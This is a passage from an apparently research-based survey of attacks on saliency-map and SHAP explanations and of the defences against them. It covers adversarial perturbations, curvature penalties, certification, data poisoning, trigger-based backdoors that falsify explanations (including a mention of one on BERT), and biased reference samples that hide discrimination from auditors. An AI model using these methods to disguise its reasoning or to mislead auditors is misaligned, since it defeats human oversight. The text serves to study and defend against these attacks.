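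An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map directly. When Dombrowski and colleagues did this with their map-copying attack, the manipulated maps matched their targets much less closely than with plain gradients. Softplus and SmoothGrad gave about equal protection, but neither stopped the attack completely. SmoothGrad's protection also varies between datasets, as the top-k attack on CIFAR-10 showed.

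### Penalties on curvature and on the map

If the deployed network is itself smooth, it can be explained directly, without a stand-in. Early attempts to train such networks added a penalty to the loss. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method from 2019, robust attribution regularisation, in which the penalty is the difference between the integrated-gradients maps of an image and a perturbed copy. Each training step then needs many gradients for each map.

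Other researchers penalised curvature, which limits how fast a gradient map can change. The full Hessian of a 224-by-224 colour photograph has about 23 billion entries, so they needed shortcuts. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues penalised only the Hessian's largest eigenvalue. Some of Dombrowski's team, in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020), estimated the Hessian's overall size and combined the penalty with softplus units and weight decay, which keeps the weights small. The stronger the penalty, the better the maps of noisy pictures correlated with those of clean ones, but random noise is a much weaker test than a deliberate attack.

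*Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) trains the network with a penalty that widens the gaps between saliency scores, rather than targeting curvature. If feature $a$ scores 0.53 and feature $b$ scores 0.47, moving each score 0.04 toward the other reverses their order. Scores of 0.8 and 0.2 would each have to move by more than 0.3. But because the penalty acts on the map, the map may improve while the network keeps using the same evidence on real data, a risk that Noppel and Wressnegger pointed out for all such training.

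### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is meant to protect a network's predictions, and it may protect saliency maps less. The network trains on the perturbations that damage its predictions most, but Ghorbani and colleagues found that the perturbations that change a saliency map most are nearly perpendicular to those.

Adversarial training does change how the maps look. The gradient maps become sparse, with most of the score on few pixels. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, offer an explanation. If an attacker may change every pixel by up to $\epsilon$, the output can move by roughly

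$$\epsilon \sum_i \left| \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \right|$$

so training against such an attacker works like a penalty on the sum of the absolute scores. Penalties of this kind favour zeros. Suppose that $b$ is always half of $a$. The models $a$ and $0.8a + 0.4b$ then give the same output on all real data. Their absolute scores sum to 1 and 1.2, so adversarial training prefers the model $a$, whose map has a single bright spot. A penalty on the sum of the squared scores would prefer the other model (0.8 against 1).

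Lunk and colleagues prove their result for networks with one hidden layer and two classes, in the limit of unlimited data, unlimited width and vanishing perturbations. They also replace adversarial training with a closely related objective that is easier to analyse. The two objectives gave very similar results in their experiments on CIFAR-10.

Sparse maps are not necessarily stable. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* compares ordinary and adversarially trained networks on two kinds of stability. Adding random noise to the pictures changed the maps of the adversarially trained networks less than those of the ordinary ones. But adversarial training worsened relative output stability, which compares the change in the map with the change in the network's outputs. So when two inputs produce almost the same outputs, their maps could differ more after adversarial training than before.

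Their remedy is to blur the network's internal signals during adversarial training. After the first block of layers, an added step smooths each grid of activations $A$ with a Gaussian filter $G_\sigma$, mixes the smoothed grids using learned weights, and adds the result to the original:

$$A + \mathrm{Conv}_{1 \times 1}\big(G_\sigma(A)\big)$$

The table gives the results for ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with the blur, in that order. The stability figures are for plain gradient maps, and lower is better.

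| Pictures | Accuracy on clean pictures | Relative output stability |
|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 89.9% / 79.9% / 80.3% | 11.03 / 13.12 / 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9% / 80.5% / 80.8% | 2.33 / 2.55 / 2.54 |
| Imagenette | 96.3% / 70.8% / 66.6% | 2.74 / 2.88 / 2.77 |

Blurring recovered much of the lost stability on FashionMNIST and Imagenette, but almost none on CIFAR-10. The effect also depends on the filter. On Imagenette, a mean or median filter brought the figure below that of ordinary training. For integrated-gradients maps on FashionMNIST, the same two filters made stability worse than adversarial training alone.

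Part of the decline under adversarial training may come from the measure itself, which divides the change in the map by the change in the output. Adversarial training is designed to keep outputs stable, so it shrinks the denominator. For example, if a map changes by 10% while the output changes by 0.5, the ratio is 0.2. If training reduces these changes to 6% and 0.2, the ratio rises to 0.3 even though the map has become more stable.

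The loss of accuracy is a bigger problem. The Imagenette network with steadier maps misclassifies a third of its pictures, while an ordinary one misclassifies 4%. The experiments also tested the maps only with random noise, so the results don't show how much an attacker could change them.

### Choosing a higher learning rate

Mehrpanah and colleagues get smoother networks without a penalty term by raising the learning rate, which sets how far training moves the weights at each step. Suppose the loss near a solution has the shape $\frac{c}{2} w^2$, where $c$ is the curvature. A step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $w$ by $1 - \eta c$. At a rate of 0.1, a curvature of 15 multiplies $w$ by −0.5 at each step, so training converges to the minimum, while a curvature of 25 multiplies it by −1.5, so training moves away from the minimum. A high learning rate therefore lets training settle only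 at flatter minima.

This concerns curvature with respect to the weights, while a saliency map depends on curvature with respect to the input. The two are related because a network multiplies its inputs by its weights, so a network that is insensitive to changes in one tends to be insensitive to changes in the other. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that a higher rate lowers the expected curvature with respect to the input, assuming among other things that training has nearly converged and that the loss is smooth.

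They trained networks from scratch on Imagenette and attacked their gradient maps. In each cell of the table, the first number is accuracy and the second is how much the attack changed the map, again on a scale from 0 to about 2.

| Training | ResNet50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% / 0.61 | 67% / 0.11 |
| Softplus from the start | 75% / 0.10 | 63% / 0.07 |
| Penalty on the size of the input gradient | 84% / 0.11 | 74% / 0.08 |
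| Adversarial training | 78% / 0.21 | 68% / 0.08 |
| Explicit search for flat valleys | 79% / 0.30 | 66% / 0.10 |
| High learning rate | 83% / 0.10 | 73% / 0.07 |

The gradient penalty gave slightly higher accuracy, but training took about four times as long. A high learning rate adds almost no training time. It also produces saliency maps that explain the network making the predictions, which smoothing after training does not.

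The ordinary networks may be a weak baseline. They had the same loss as the networks with the high learning rate, so the six-point difference in accuracy suggests that their learning rate was too low. If so, the practical advice is to tune the learning rate before trying anything more elaborate. Mehrpanah and colleagues leave open whether the benefit carries over to full ImageNet or to pretrained networks.

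The benefit often doesn't carry over to maps made from a transformer's attention weights. A higher learning rate lets the network concentrate its attention on fewer places, which gives an attacker more attention to shift. If two words must each get between 40% and 60% of the attention, an attacker can shift at most 20 percentage points from one to the other, but without that limit the attacker can shift all of it. Mehrpanah and colleagues restored the benefit by removing the step that makes the attention weights sum to 1, but this changes the architecture and prevents the reuse of existing pretrained weights.

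### Guiding the map during adversarial training

Chen and colleagues combine adversarial training with direct control of the Grad-CAM map. Their loss adds three terms to the usual one. The most relevant compares a picture $x$ with a copy $x'$ that an attacker has perturbed to cause a wrong prediction:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x) \,\|\, f(x')\big) + \lambda \, \lVert g(f,x) - g(f,x') \rVert_2$$

One term has two parts. The first measures the difference between two sets of probabilities to keep the predictions similar, and the second keeps the maps similar. Another term pulls the map towards a guide picture that shows where the important content is. The last term applies similar constraints to blends of two pictures of the same class and discourages widespread highlights.

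Human-drawn guides are expensive, so Chen and colleagues use a greyscale copy of the picture, which they argue captures contrast and the outlines of objects. But brightness does not reliably show which parts of a picture matter. For a black dog on snow, the guide would push the network to highlight the snow.

They tested a ResNet50 on two collections of photographs, with perturbations of up to about 5 brightness steps. On LabelMe, a set of everyday photographs, it classified 56% of the perturbed photographs correctly, while none of the seven other training methods exceeded 8%. Accuracy on clean photographs stayed competitive, and each pass through the data took about 16% longer. With larger perturbations, accuracy on wildlife photographs from camera traps fell to between 10% and 20%.

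The guide picture contributes little to accuracy on perturbed pictures. Without it, the network was equally accurate on LabelMe and seven points more accurate on one of the camera-trap sets. Its effect on the maps was mixed. Chen and colleagues measured how far the class probability fell when they removed the highlighted region. Adding the guide increased the drop from 38 to 58 points at one camera location but reduced it from 26 to 20 on LabelMe.

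All the attacks in these experiments tried to change the label rather than the saliency map. The evidence that the maps stay stable consists of example heatmaps for three pictures, also from these attacks. The training has the same limitation, because $x'$ is the perturbed copy that most damages the prediction, and a different perturbation might change the map much more.

### Averaging several explanation methods

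Rieger and Hansen defend saliency maps without changing the network. They compute maps with several explanation methods, scale each map so that its scores sum to 1, and show the average. An attacker then has to fool all the methods with a single perturbation.

They also give a statistical argument. Suppose a correct map $m$ exists, and $J$ methods give the maps $m_1, \dots, m_J$ with the average $\bar m$. Then

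$$\frac{1}{J} \sum_j \lVert m_j - m \rVert^2 = \lVert \bar m - m \rVert^2 + \frac{1}{J} \sum_j \lVert m_j - \bar m \rVert^2$$

The left side is the typical error of a single method. The last term is never negative, so the average map's error is at most the typical one. For example, if the correct map is $(0.6, 0.4)$ and two methods give $(0.8, 0.2)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$, their squared errors are 0.08 and 0.02. The average map, $(0.65, 0.35)$, has an error of 0.005.

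Averaging doesn't help against an attack that shifts all the explanations the same way, because the gain comes entirely from disagreement between the methods. In the $\max(a, b)$ example, the gradient and integrated gradients both flip between the two neighbouring inputs, while SHAP barely moves. The average of the three goes from $(0.83, 0.17)$ to $(0.17, 0.83)$, still nearly a complete reversal.

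Rieger and Hansen first tested a VGG16 against an attacker who targets a different method from the one displayed. Perturbations aimed at guided backpropagation had much less effect on the relevance maps. In a second test, the attacker targeted an average of plain gradients, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation, knowing which methods it combined and in what proportions. The attack tried to copy the map of another picture, and the table shows the average increase in the map's similarity to that target over 100 photographs.

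| Map under attack | Rise in correlation with the target | Rise in top-10% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Average of the first three | 0.54 | 0.24 |

Averaging weakened the attack but did not stop it, as correlation still rose by 0.54, which is a large change. In another test, the attacker tried to erase the scores from a square in the middle of the picture. The average map kept 14% of the original score there, compared with 1% to 6% for the individual methods, but a viewer would still see an almost empty square.

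The comparison probably makes the average look somewhat more robust than it is. The pictures perturbed to fool it were changed less than any of the others, with about half the mean squared change of the pictures that fooled plain gradients. Rieger and Hansen take this as a further sign of robustness, but it could also mean that the attacker could have perturbed the pictures more and didn't.

Averaging saliency maps from different methods takes only as much computation as producing the individual maps. Integrated gradients was left out of the average because it takes about thirty times as long as the other methods. The average is harder to interpret than a single map, because a plain gradient measures sensitivity and a relevance map divides up the output, so an averaged score measures neither. Showing the maps side by side would take the same amount of computation and let the viewer see when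 they disagree.

### Certifying individual pixels

The defences so far are supported only by experiments, so a better attack could overturn the results. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation up to a given size can change a stated part of the map. Certificates from 2019 onwards covered the map as a whole, for example by guaranteeing a minimum top-k overlap. If the guaranteed overlap is 60%, the viewer doesn't know which of the highlighted pixels would stay highlighted.

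Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify each pixel separately. Their procedure works with any explanation method:

1. Turn the map into a yes-or-no picture. The top $K$ per cent of pixels count as important and the rest as unimportant.
2. Make 100 copies of the photograph, add random noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.15$ to each, and compute a yes-or-no picture for every copy.
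3. Let the copies vote on each pixel.
4. Certify the pixel as important or unimportant if the votes show, with 99.9% confidence, that more than $\tau = 75\%$ of all possible noisy copies would agree. Otherwise, leave the pixel undecided.

In the model $\max(a, b)$ with $K = 50$, one of the two inputs counts as important. At $(1, 0.5)$, the gradient ranks $a$ first in 99% of noisy copies, so the procedure certifies $a$. At $(1.000, 0.990)$, where a tiny perturbation can flip the map, the gradient ranks $a$ first in only 52% of copies, so the procedure leaves both inputs undecided.

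The guarantee follows from the overlap between two clouds of noise. When an attacker moves the photograph by a distance $r$, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it, but most of the new cloud covers the same ground as the old one. If a share $\tau$ of the old cloud voted for a pixel, the share in the new cloud is at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\tau) - r/\sigma\big)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. This stays above one half as long as $r$ is smaller than

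$$R = \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(\tau) = 0.15 \times 0.674 \approx 0.10$$

No perturbation shorter than 0.10 can reverse the majority vote on a certified pixel. The guarantee covers only the vote, so the original map can still change.

A higher threshold would give a larger radius but require more copies. At $\tau = 0.95$, Anani and colleagues could not certify any pixels, because even a unanimous vote from 100 copies is not enough. A pixel with a true share of exactly 95% would win all 100 votes with a probability of 0.6%, and the procedure allows an error probability of only 0.1%.

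A radius of 0.10 is very small, because it measures the length of the perturbation over all 150,528 values of a photograph. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the certificate covers a change of 25 brightness steps in one colour value of one pixel, or 0.07 steps in every value. The attacks by Ghorbani and colleagues allowed 2 to 8 steps in every value, and even 2 steps give a length of about 3. Certifying that length with the same threshold would require noise with a standard deviation 4.5 times the range from black to white, which would make the photograph unrecognisable. The largest radius that Anani and colleagues tested was 0.22.

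One study compared 12 explanation methods on five ImageNet networks, using 100 photographs. Among maps computed down to the input pixels, the most certified pixels came from RISE, which covers the picture with thousands of random masks and records how the output changes. Layer-wise relevance propagation came second. Integrated gradients and gradient times input had almost none. Maps from the last layer of the network, such as Grad-CAM's, generally did better because noise disturbs coarse features less.

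They also arranged four photographs of different classes in a grid and checked whether the certified pixels for a class fell on the photograph of that class. With $K = 10$, the pixels almost always did for RISE, relevance propagation and a method that slides a grey mask over the picture. Certifying RISE takes 600,000 runs of the network per photograph, because each map needs 6,000 masked copies and the vote needs 100 maps.

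### Stable maps that are wrong

Stability alone doesn't make a map correct. A method that highlighted the border of every picture would withstand any perturbation. If Heo and colleagues' location fooling fully succeeded on a network, the network's maps would also withstand any perturbation, and the pixel certificates would presumably confirm the border as important. Chen and colleagues raise this objection to earlier training methods, noting that a network's map can be very stable and still highlight a misleading region.

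Anani and colleagues found that on ResNet-18, plain gradients and guided backpropagation at the last layer had the highest share of certified pixels of all the methods. But the maps were nearly constant grid patterns, and they did no better than chance in the test with four photographs. Removing the highlighted pixels still made the network's confidence collapse, which would normally count as evidence that a map is right. Anani and colleagues suspect that deleting a regular grid of pixels damages any photograph, even if the grid has nothing to do with the class.

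Viewers are unlikely to correct for this. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated gradient maps from 1 to 5. Their average agreement that they trusted the network's classification was 2.02 for ordinary training, 3.08 for adversarial training and 3.14 for adversarial training with the blur. The networks whose maps inspired more trust were about ten percentage points less accurate. Participants described the ordinary maps as noisy, but some of that noise may have accurately reflected how the network behaves.

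### Comparing inputs with similar outputs

In December 2025, Kiourti and colleagues turned their idea of comparing maps only among inputs with similar outputs into a measure of robustness, the average difference

$$\mathrm{OSR}(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert g(f,x) - g(f,\tilde x) \rVert_2\big]$$

over inputs $\tilde x$ that lie close to $x$ and whose score for the predicted class differs by at most $\delta$.

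To find such inputs, the method trains a small image generator for each picture on about 1,500 copies of it. An extra term in the loss steers the scores of the generated pictures into the allowed range. This takes 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 picture and about three minutes for a chest X-ray.

They trained an accurate and an inaccurate network on each of three datasets and ranked up to eight explanation methods on both. Their measure always ranked the methods in the same order for both networks. An older measure, which takes the largest change in the map among nearby training examples, ranked them differently for the two networks. On handwritten digits, for instance, it ranked SmoothGrad second for the accurate network and first for the inaccurate one.

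A consistent ranking helps someone choose an explanation method, but deciding whether to trust a particular network's maps requires knowing how much those maps can change. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that this can vary sixfold with the learning rate alone.

The allowed range is also wide, because Kiourti and colleagues deliberately chose a large $\delta$, which is 5 in their example pictures. If the other classes' scores don't change, raising a class's score by 5 takes its probability from 0.5 to 0.99, and few people would call those two outputs similar.

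The measure also favours methods that give small scores, and a method that gave every pixel zero would count as perfectly robust. Kiourti and colleagues therefore report fidelity as well. They blank out random sets of pixels and check how well the sum of the blanked pixels' scores predicts the drop in the output. SmoothGrad ranked second for robustness but last for fidelity, while integrated gradients and gradient times input did well on fidelity and badly on robustness.

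One question is whether robustness and fidelity trade off in general. Some of the apparent trade-off comes from the fidelity test itself. For the model $3a + b$ at $(1, 2)$, setting $a$ to zero lowers the output by 3 and setting $b$ to zero lowers it by 2. Gradient times input gives exactly these scores, $(3, 2)$. The gradient and SmoothGrad both give $(3, 1)$, because they measure how sensitive the output is to each input.

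## Poisoned training data, triggers and biased reference samples

Defences against perturbed inputs assume that the attacker arrives after an honest developer has trained the model. An attacker can also act before or during training, or can leave the model and the explained input unchanged and alter the reference samples that the explanation method uses for comparison. People often call all of these attacks data poisoning, but they require very different access. Someone who adds examples to a training set depends on another person's training run to produce the false map. Someone who runs the training can build the false map into the training objective, as Heo and colleagues did when they changed the maps for every input. Someone who picks the reference samples for SHAP needs no influence over the model.

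### Changing only the training examples

In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Outcome Interpretations of Predictive Models*, Zhang, Gao and Su (2021) tried to change the saliency map of one chosen test picture by adding examples to the training set. The victim then trains the network in the ordinary way. The added examples are slightly altered copies of the chosen picture and of training pictures from the same class. They surround the chosen picture in the network's feature space.

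Surrounding a point works because neighbouring examples constrain the slope between them. Suppose a flexible model has learned $3a + b$, and so outputs 5 at $(1, 2)$. An attacker adds the examples $(0.9, 2)$ and $(1.1, 2)$, both with output 5, where the correct values would be 4.7 and 5.3. A model that fits them has an average slope of zero in $a$ between the two points, so $a$ tends to disappear from the gradient map there. Labels constrain the slope less in classification, because if all the neighbours of a beagle are labelled "beagle", nearly any slope fits them.

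Zhang and colleagues therefore search for examples that have the right effect on training. For a poisoned example $P$, a target picture $T$ of class $c$ and a desired map $m$, they minimise

$$\lVert g(f_{\hat\theta}, T) - m \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \lVert P - T \rVert^2 + \lambda_2 \, \mathcal{L}(T, c, \hat\theta)$$

where $\hat\theta$ stands for the weights that training produces from the clean and poisoned examples together. The first part pulls the target's map towards the desired one, the second keeps the poisoned example close to the target so that it has influence there, and the third preserves the target's label. An exact solution would require retraining the network for every candidate $P$. Zhang and colleagues instead alternate small updates to the examples and to the network. They do this on several networks with different starting weights, because the victim's training run will not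 match the attacker's. They also assume that the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights, and the explanation method.

They tested the attack on photographs of 120 dog breeds and on the medical records of 9,703 women aged 65 or older, with ten targets from each. The explanation methods were plain gradients and CAM, a forerunner of Grad-CAM that takes the weight of each activation grid from the network's last layer. For comparison, they made simpler poison by blending the target with training examples whose maps already resembled the desired one. The table gives the intersection over union between the resulting and desired maps.

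| Data and explanation method | Blended examples | Optimised examples |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs, gradient | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Dogs, CAM | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| Medical records, gradient | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Medical records, CAM | 0.17 | 0.40 |

If the two highlighted areas are equally large, a value of 0.31 means that a little under half of each area overlaps the other. In the example photograph, the attacker wanted a highlight at the middle left. The dog's original highlight grew and shifted in that direction, so the viewer sees a map that is partly false. It is hard to say how far the attack moved the maps or whether it made the networks less accurate, because Zhang and colleagues don't report how well the maps matched the target before poisoning or how accurate the poisoned networks were.

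The number of poisoned examples varied between targets but was typically below 10% of the training set. For the dogs, that allows up to about 1,850 poisoned pictures to change one map. Noppel and Wressnegger call the value of pure poisoning an open question because of requirements like this. They also see no obvious way for an attacker to control maps by altering only inputs or labels, since ordinary training does not use the maps. The results from Zhang and colleagues seem to support their view. The attacker must also have the target picture before training starts, so most pictures explained after the network is deployed cannot be targets.

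### Building a trigger into the network

An attacker who controls the whole training procedure can plant a backdoor that a buyer won't notice if they test the network only on ordinary pictures. Attackers often have this opportunity because many companies download trained networks or pay someone else to train them.

Viering and colleagues built such a network by hand. Grad-CAM adds up weighted activation grids, so one extra grid with huge values and a huge weight can dominate the map. In the earlier example, the grids $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ with weights $1$ and $-1$ gave the map $(2, 0)$. Suppose the class score is the weighted total of all the grid values, which is 1. An extra grid $(0, 100)$ with a weight of 10 raises the score by 1,000. A constant of −1,000 in the next layer brings the score back to 1, but the map is now $(2, 999)$.

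In this way, they made a VGG16 show a blank map, or a picture of a smiley, for every ImageNet photograph, while its accuracy stayed at 71.6%. A map that never changes would soon look suspicious, so they also added a side branch that computes the extra grid from the photograph. The branch feeds into the class scores through a sawtooth function, which is very steep but never adds more than 0.01. With random weights in the branch, each photograph got its own meaningless map. The facade that Wang and colleagues attached to BERT also combines steep slopes with tiny values.

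For the backdoor, the branch contains a single filter that responds to a smiley sticker. Without stickers, the network's maps and accuracy were identical to the original's. With three stickers on each photograph, Grad-CAM highlighted the stickers, although the label still came from the rest of the picture. Accuracy fell to 69.0% in both the backdoored and original networks, so the stickers caused the loss, not the backdoor. Anyone who compared the network's structure with a standard VGG16 would find the additional branch.

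In *Backdoor Attacks on the DNN Interpretation System*, Fang and Choromanska (2020) trained a network to respond to a trigger without changing the network's structure. They trained it to label pictures correctly with or without the trigger, and to match the original network's saliency maps when the trigger was absent. For pictures with the trigger, they used two versions of passive fooling. In one, they trained the network to produce a map that highlights the border, and in the other, a map that gives low scores to the parts that used to rank highest.

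The triggers look harmless. For photographs of 200 bird species, the trigger was a popular photo filter. For chest X-rays, it was a moiré pattern, the wavy lines that appear when someone photographs a screen. A doctor who photographed an X-ray on a monitor might set off the backdoor by accident.

The table gives the fooling success rate in per cent on pictures with the trigger, first for the border version and then for the version that lowers the top scores. VisualBackProp traces strong activations back to the input without using gradients.

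| Explanation method | VGG19, birds | ResNet50, birds | DenseNet121, X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 99.5 / 98.1 | 99.8 / 99.7 | 83.7 / 88.0 |
| Plain gradient | 79.1 / 59.6 | 43.5 / 47.1 | 75.0 / 63.1 |
| VisualBackProp | 99.7 / 96.4 | 99.9 / 77.3 | 94.0 / 99.2 |

Without the trigger, between 91% and 100% of the maps still counted as correct. Because Fang and Choromanska set the threshold for success separately for each network and explanation method, small differences between cells mean little. Plain gradients were clearly the hardest to control.

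The attacks' effect on accuracy varied. On clean bird photographs, attacks on Grad-CAM lowered VGG19's top-1 accuracy from 80.6% to 79.2% at worst, and slightly raised ResNet50's. The border attack on plain gradients lowered VGG19's to 73.3%, which a buyer who knew the expected figure might notice. For the X-rays, the measure was the chance that the network scores a picture showing a disease above one without it, averaged over 14 diseases. This fell from 0.837 to 0.822 at worst.

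They also demonstrated the idea on tabular data, with a network that predicts whether credit-card customers will default. The gradient map normally ranks the credit limit and payment history highest. The trigger is "unknown" in both the education and marital-status fields, and it makes sex rank first. This is active fooling because a bank's own staff could wrongly conclude that the network discriminates.

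In another experiment, Fang and Choromanska reversed this, so that the network shows false maps by default and correct ones only when the picture contains the trigger. A company could use the trigger like a password, so that only selected customers get correct maps.

### Three outcomes when the trigger appears

A trigger can change the prediction as well as the map. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger, 2022) distinguishes three outcomes, and in all three, pictures without the trigger keep their usual predictions and maps.

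| Outcome | Prediction with the trigger | Map with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Fooled explanation | Stays the same | Becomes false |
| Red herring | Changes to the attacker's class | Becomes false |
| Full disguise | Changes to the attacker's class | Stays as it was without the trigger |

Only the first is fooling in the sense used here, but the other two matter because people use saliency maps to look for backdoors. A map for an ordinary backdoored network tends to highlight the trigger, which reveals the attack. A red herring makes the map highlight something else, and a full disguise makes the map look right for the picture.

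Noppel and colleagues tested all three attacks on a small ResNet20 for CIFAR-10 that had an accuracy of 91.9% before the attacks. On pictures without the trigger, accuracy stayed between 90.9% and 92.0%. When the attack aimed only to falsify the map, accuracy on pictures with the trigger was 82% to 87% for plain gradients and about 89% for Grad-CAM and a relevance-based method. In the red-herring and full-disguise experiments, the trigger produced the attacker's class at least 99.6% of the time. For the maps themselves, they report the distance from the target map rather than a success rate, which they argue would depend on an arbitrary threshold. Grad-CAM and relevance maps came close to the target, while gradient maps, which consist of scattered bright dots, matched it less reliably.

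They also built a red herring into a detector for malicious Android apps. Without the trigger, the detector's F1 score fell only from 0.679 to 0.672, and about nine of the ten highest-ranked features in each explanation stayed the same. With the trigger, the detector labeled every malicious app harmless, and practically all of the ten highest-ranked features were ones the attacker had chosen because they are common in harmless apps, so an analyst who had time to check only those ten would find nothing wrong. Full disguise would be a poor choice here because an explanation full of malicious features would contradict the label "harmless".

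### Choosing whom SHAP compares

Biased reference samples mainly threaten feature rankings for tabular data, where SHAP is commonly used to audit for discrimination. Image methods also use reference inputs, such as the baseline in integrated gradients, but the main demonstrations use records about people.

Suppose a company's hiring model scores applicants by their points for qualifications but gives every man at least 4. A woman with no points gets 0. To explain why women score lower, an auditor uses SHAP to compare her with a reference sample of men.

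| Reference man | His output | Gender's score | Qualifications' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No points | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| 4 points | 4 | −2 | −2 |

The first man differs from the woman only in gender, so SHAP attributes the whole difference in output to gender. With the second man, the output stays at 4 if only one feature changes and falls to 0 if both do, so SHAP splits the difference equally. If half of the men are of each kind, the averages over all of them are −3 for gender and −1 for qualifications. A company that supplies only the second kind, the men with 4 points, as reference samples gets −2 for each feature. The model and the woman's form are unchanged, and the men's outputs all equal 4, as they did in the full data.

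The trick works because the effect of gender depends on qualifications. If the model added 4 points for every man regardless of qualifications, gender would score −4 in a comparison with any man, so choosing different men would not change the score.

Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022), in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, turned this into a general attack. An auditor already knows that a model favours one group. The company replies that the difference comes from legitimate features, and the auditor asks for samples from both groups to compute SHAP scores. The company draws one group fairly. From the other, it draws real records $z_j$ with unequal probabilities $\omega_j$, chosen to minimise

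$$\beta \sum_j \omega_j \, \phi_s(z_j) + \lambda W$$

Here $\phi_s(z_j)$ is the sensitive feature's average score when $z_j$ is the reference, and $\beta$ is $1$ or $-1$, chosen so that the first term measures the score's size. $W$ measures how far the model's outputs on the biased sample differ from its outputs on the whole group. A larger $\lambda$ makes the sample harder to detect but hides less of the sensitive feature's importance.

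*Manipulating SHAP via Adversarial Data Perturbations (Student Abstract)* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2022) describes an earlier method that alters the values in the reference records. Laberge and colleagues found that auditors would regularly catch this, because it can create unrealistic records and does nothing to keep the sample similar to the original data. Their own attack uses only records of real people.

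They ran 46 attacks on models for four datasets, with 200 records in each sample. The attacks cut the sensitive feature's importance by a median of about 90% for race in reoffending records and for age in a bank's marketing data, and by about 50% for gender in census income data and for the share of white residents in crime data. In one income model, gender was the feature that counted most against women before the attack and ranked sixth afterward.

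The attack hides one sensitive feature at a time, although Laberge and colleagues report preliminary results for hiding several at once. It also applies only to the usual form of SHAP, which fills in missing features while ignoring how they relate to the others.

### Networks that explain themselves with examples

Some researchers hope to avoid false maps by building the explanation into the network. A prototype-based network stores patches from its training pictures and classifies a new picture by how closely its parts resemble them. The viewer sees pairs of patches, such as a wing in the new picture beside a similar wing from the training set.

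In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) replaced each bird patch stored in a network called ProtoViT with the patch from photographs of cars that was closest to it in the network's internal representation. They then retrained the last layer. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of three versions of the network on 200 bird species.

| Version | Bird patches | Patches of other bird species | Car patches |
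|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5 | 79.7 | 77.8 |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1 | 84.2 | 83.6 |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2 | 85.6 | 85.7 |

The viewer now learns that the network recognised a least auklet mainly because the bird's eye resembles a headlight. This is a strange case of passive fooling because the two patches really are similar in the network's internal representation, though not in a way that a person can use. Baniecki and Biecek argue that ordinary prototypes have the same defect, and that people overlook it when two bird patches appear side by side because they supply a plausible reason for the match themselves. People would notice a headlight, but they might well accept patches from other bird species.

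They also planted backdoors in PIP-Net, a prototype network on which the substitution attack doesn't work because it doesn't copy its prototypes from training patches. The networks classified skin lesions as benign or malignant and bone X-rays as normal or abnormal. A small patch in any corner of the image was meant to flip the diagnosis while leaving the highlighted prototypes unchanged, as in full disguise. One ConvNeXt network for skin lesions barely lost accuracy (87.6% to 87.5%), and the trigger changed 91% of its diagnoses. A ResNet-18 for bone X-rays lost 4.5 percentage points of accuracy, and the trigger worked 77% of the time.

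In a red-herring version of the attack, the new highlights could support the false diagnosis. Adding the trigger changed the explanation by about 26 times the difference measured without any trigger, compared with 1.3 times for full disguise. Even a network designed to explain itself can therefore be manipulated so that its explanations don't show why its diagnosis changed.

Baniecki and Biecek expect concept bottleneck models to be more resistant to manipulation. These models first predict named features, such as the colour of a wing, and then use them to classify the image. Developers train the feature predictions on human labels, and a viewer can check the predicted features against the picture. Baniecki and Biecek infer this resistance from the models' design, as their experiments covered only prototype networks.

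### Training shared among many participants

In federated learning, participants such as hospitals train a shared model without pooling their data. Each trains the model on its own records and sends the resulting model changes to a central server, which combines them. A dishonest participant therefore controls only its own part of the training.

*Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2026) studies poisoned explanations in this setting. In its system, xFedAlign, each participant fits a small model that imitates the shared one and sends the server a short list of the most important features for each class. The server takes the median of each feature's reported scores and sends the results back as a common reference. Each participant then adjusts its small model to move its explanations towards the reference. The shared model's training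 continues as usual.

Taking the median of participants' scores limits how far a few dishonest participants can shift the result. If three participants report scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 for a feature and a fourth reports 9, the average is 2.65 but the median is 0.55. If most participants were dishonest, they could control the median.

Wasif and colleagues tested poisoning on handwritten digits with eight participants. They measured the percentage of the 128 highest-ranked pixels that the attack pushed out of the top group, averaged over several attack strengths.

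| System | Similar data at each participant | Very different data at each participant |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary federated learning | 23.1 | 23.3 |
| Explanations kept local | 23.1 | 23.3 |
| Explanations averaged by the server | 23.1 | 23.3 |
| Simple, readable shared model | 23.3 | 24.5 |
| xFedAlign | 12.2 | 16.3 |

xFedAlign roughly halved the damage in the easier setting and reduced it by less than a third in the harder one, with the same accuracy as ordinary federated learning. But the first three systems have identical results, even though only one of them shares explanations with the server. That makes it difficult to tell how much of the improvement comes from protecting the shared explanations. The experiment also says little about larger images, where an attacker would have more room to move the highlight.

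### Which defences worked when tested

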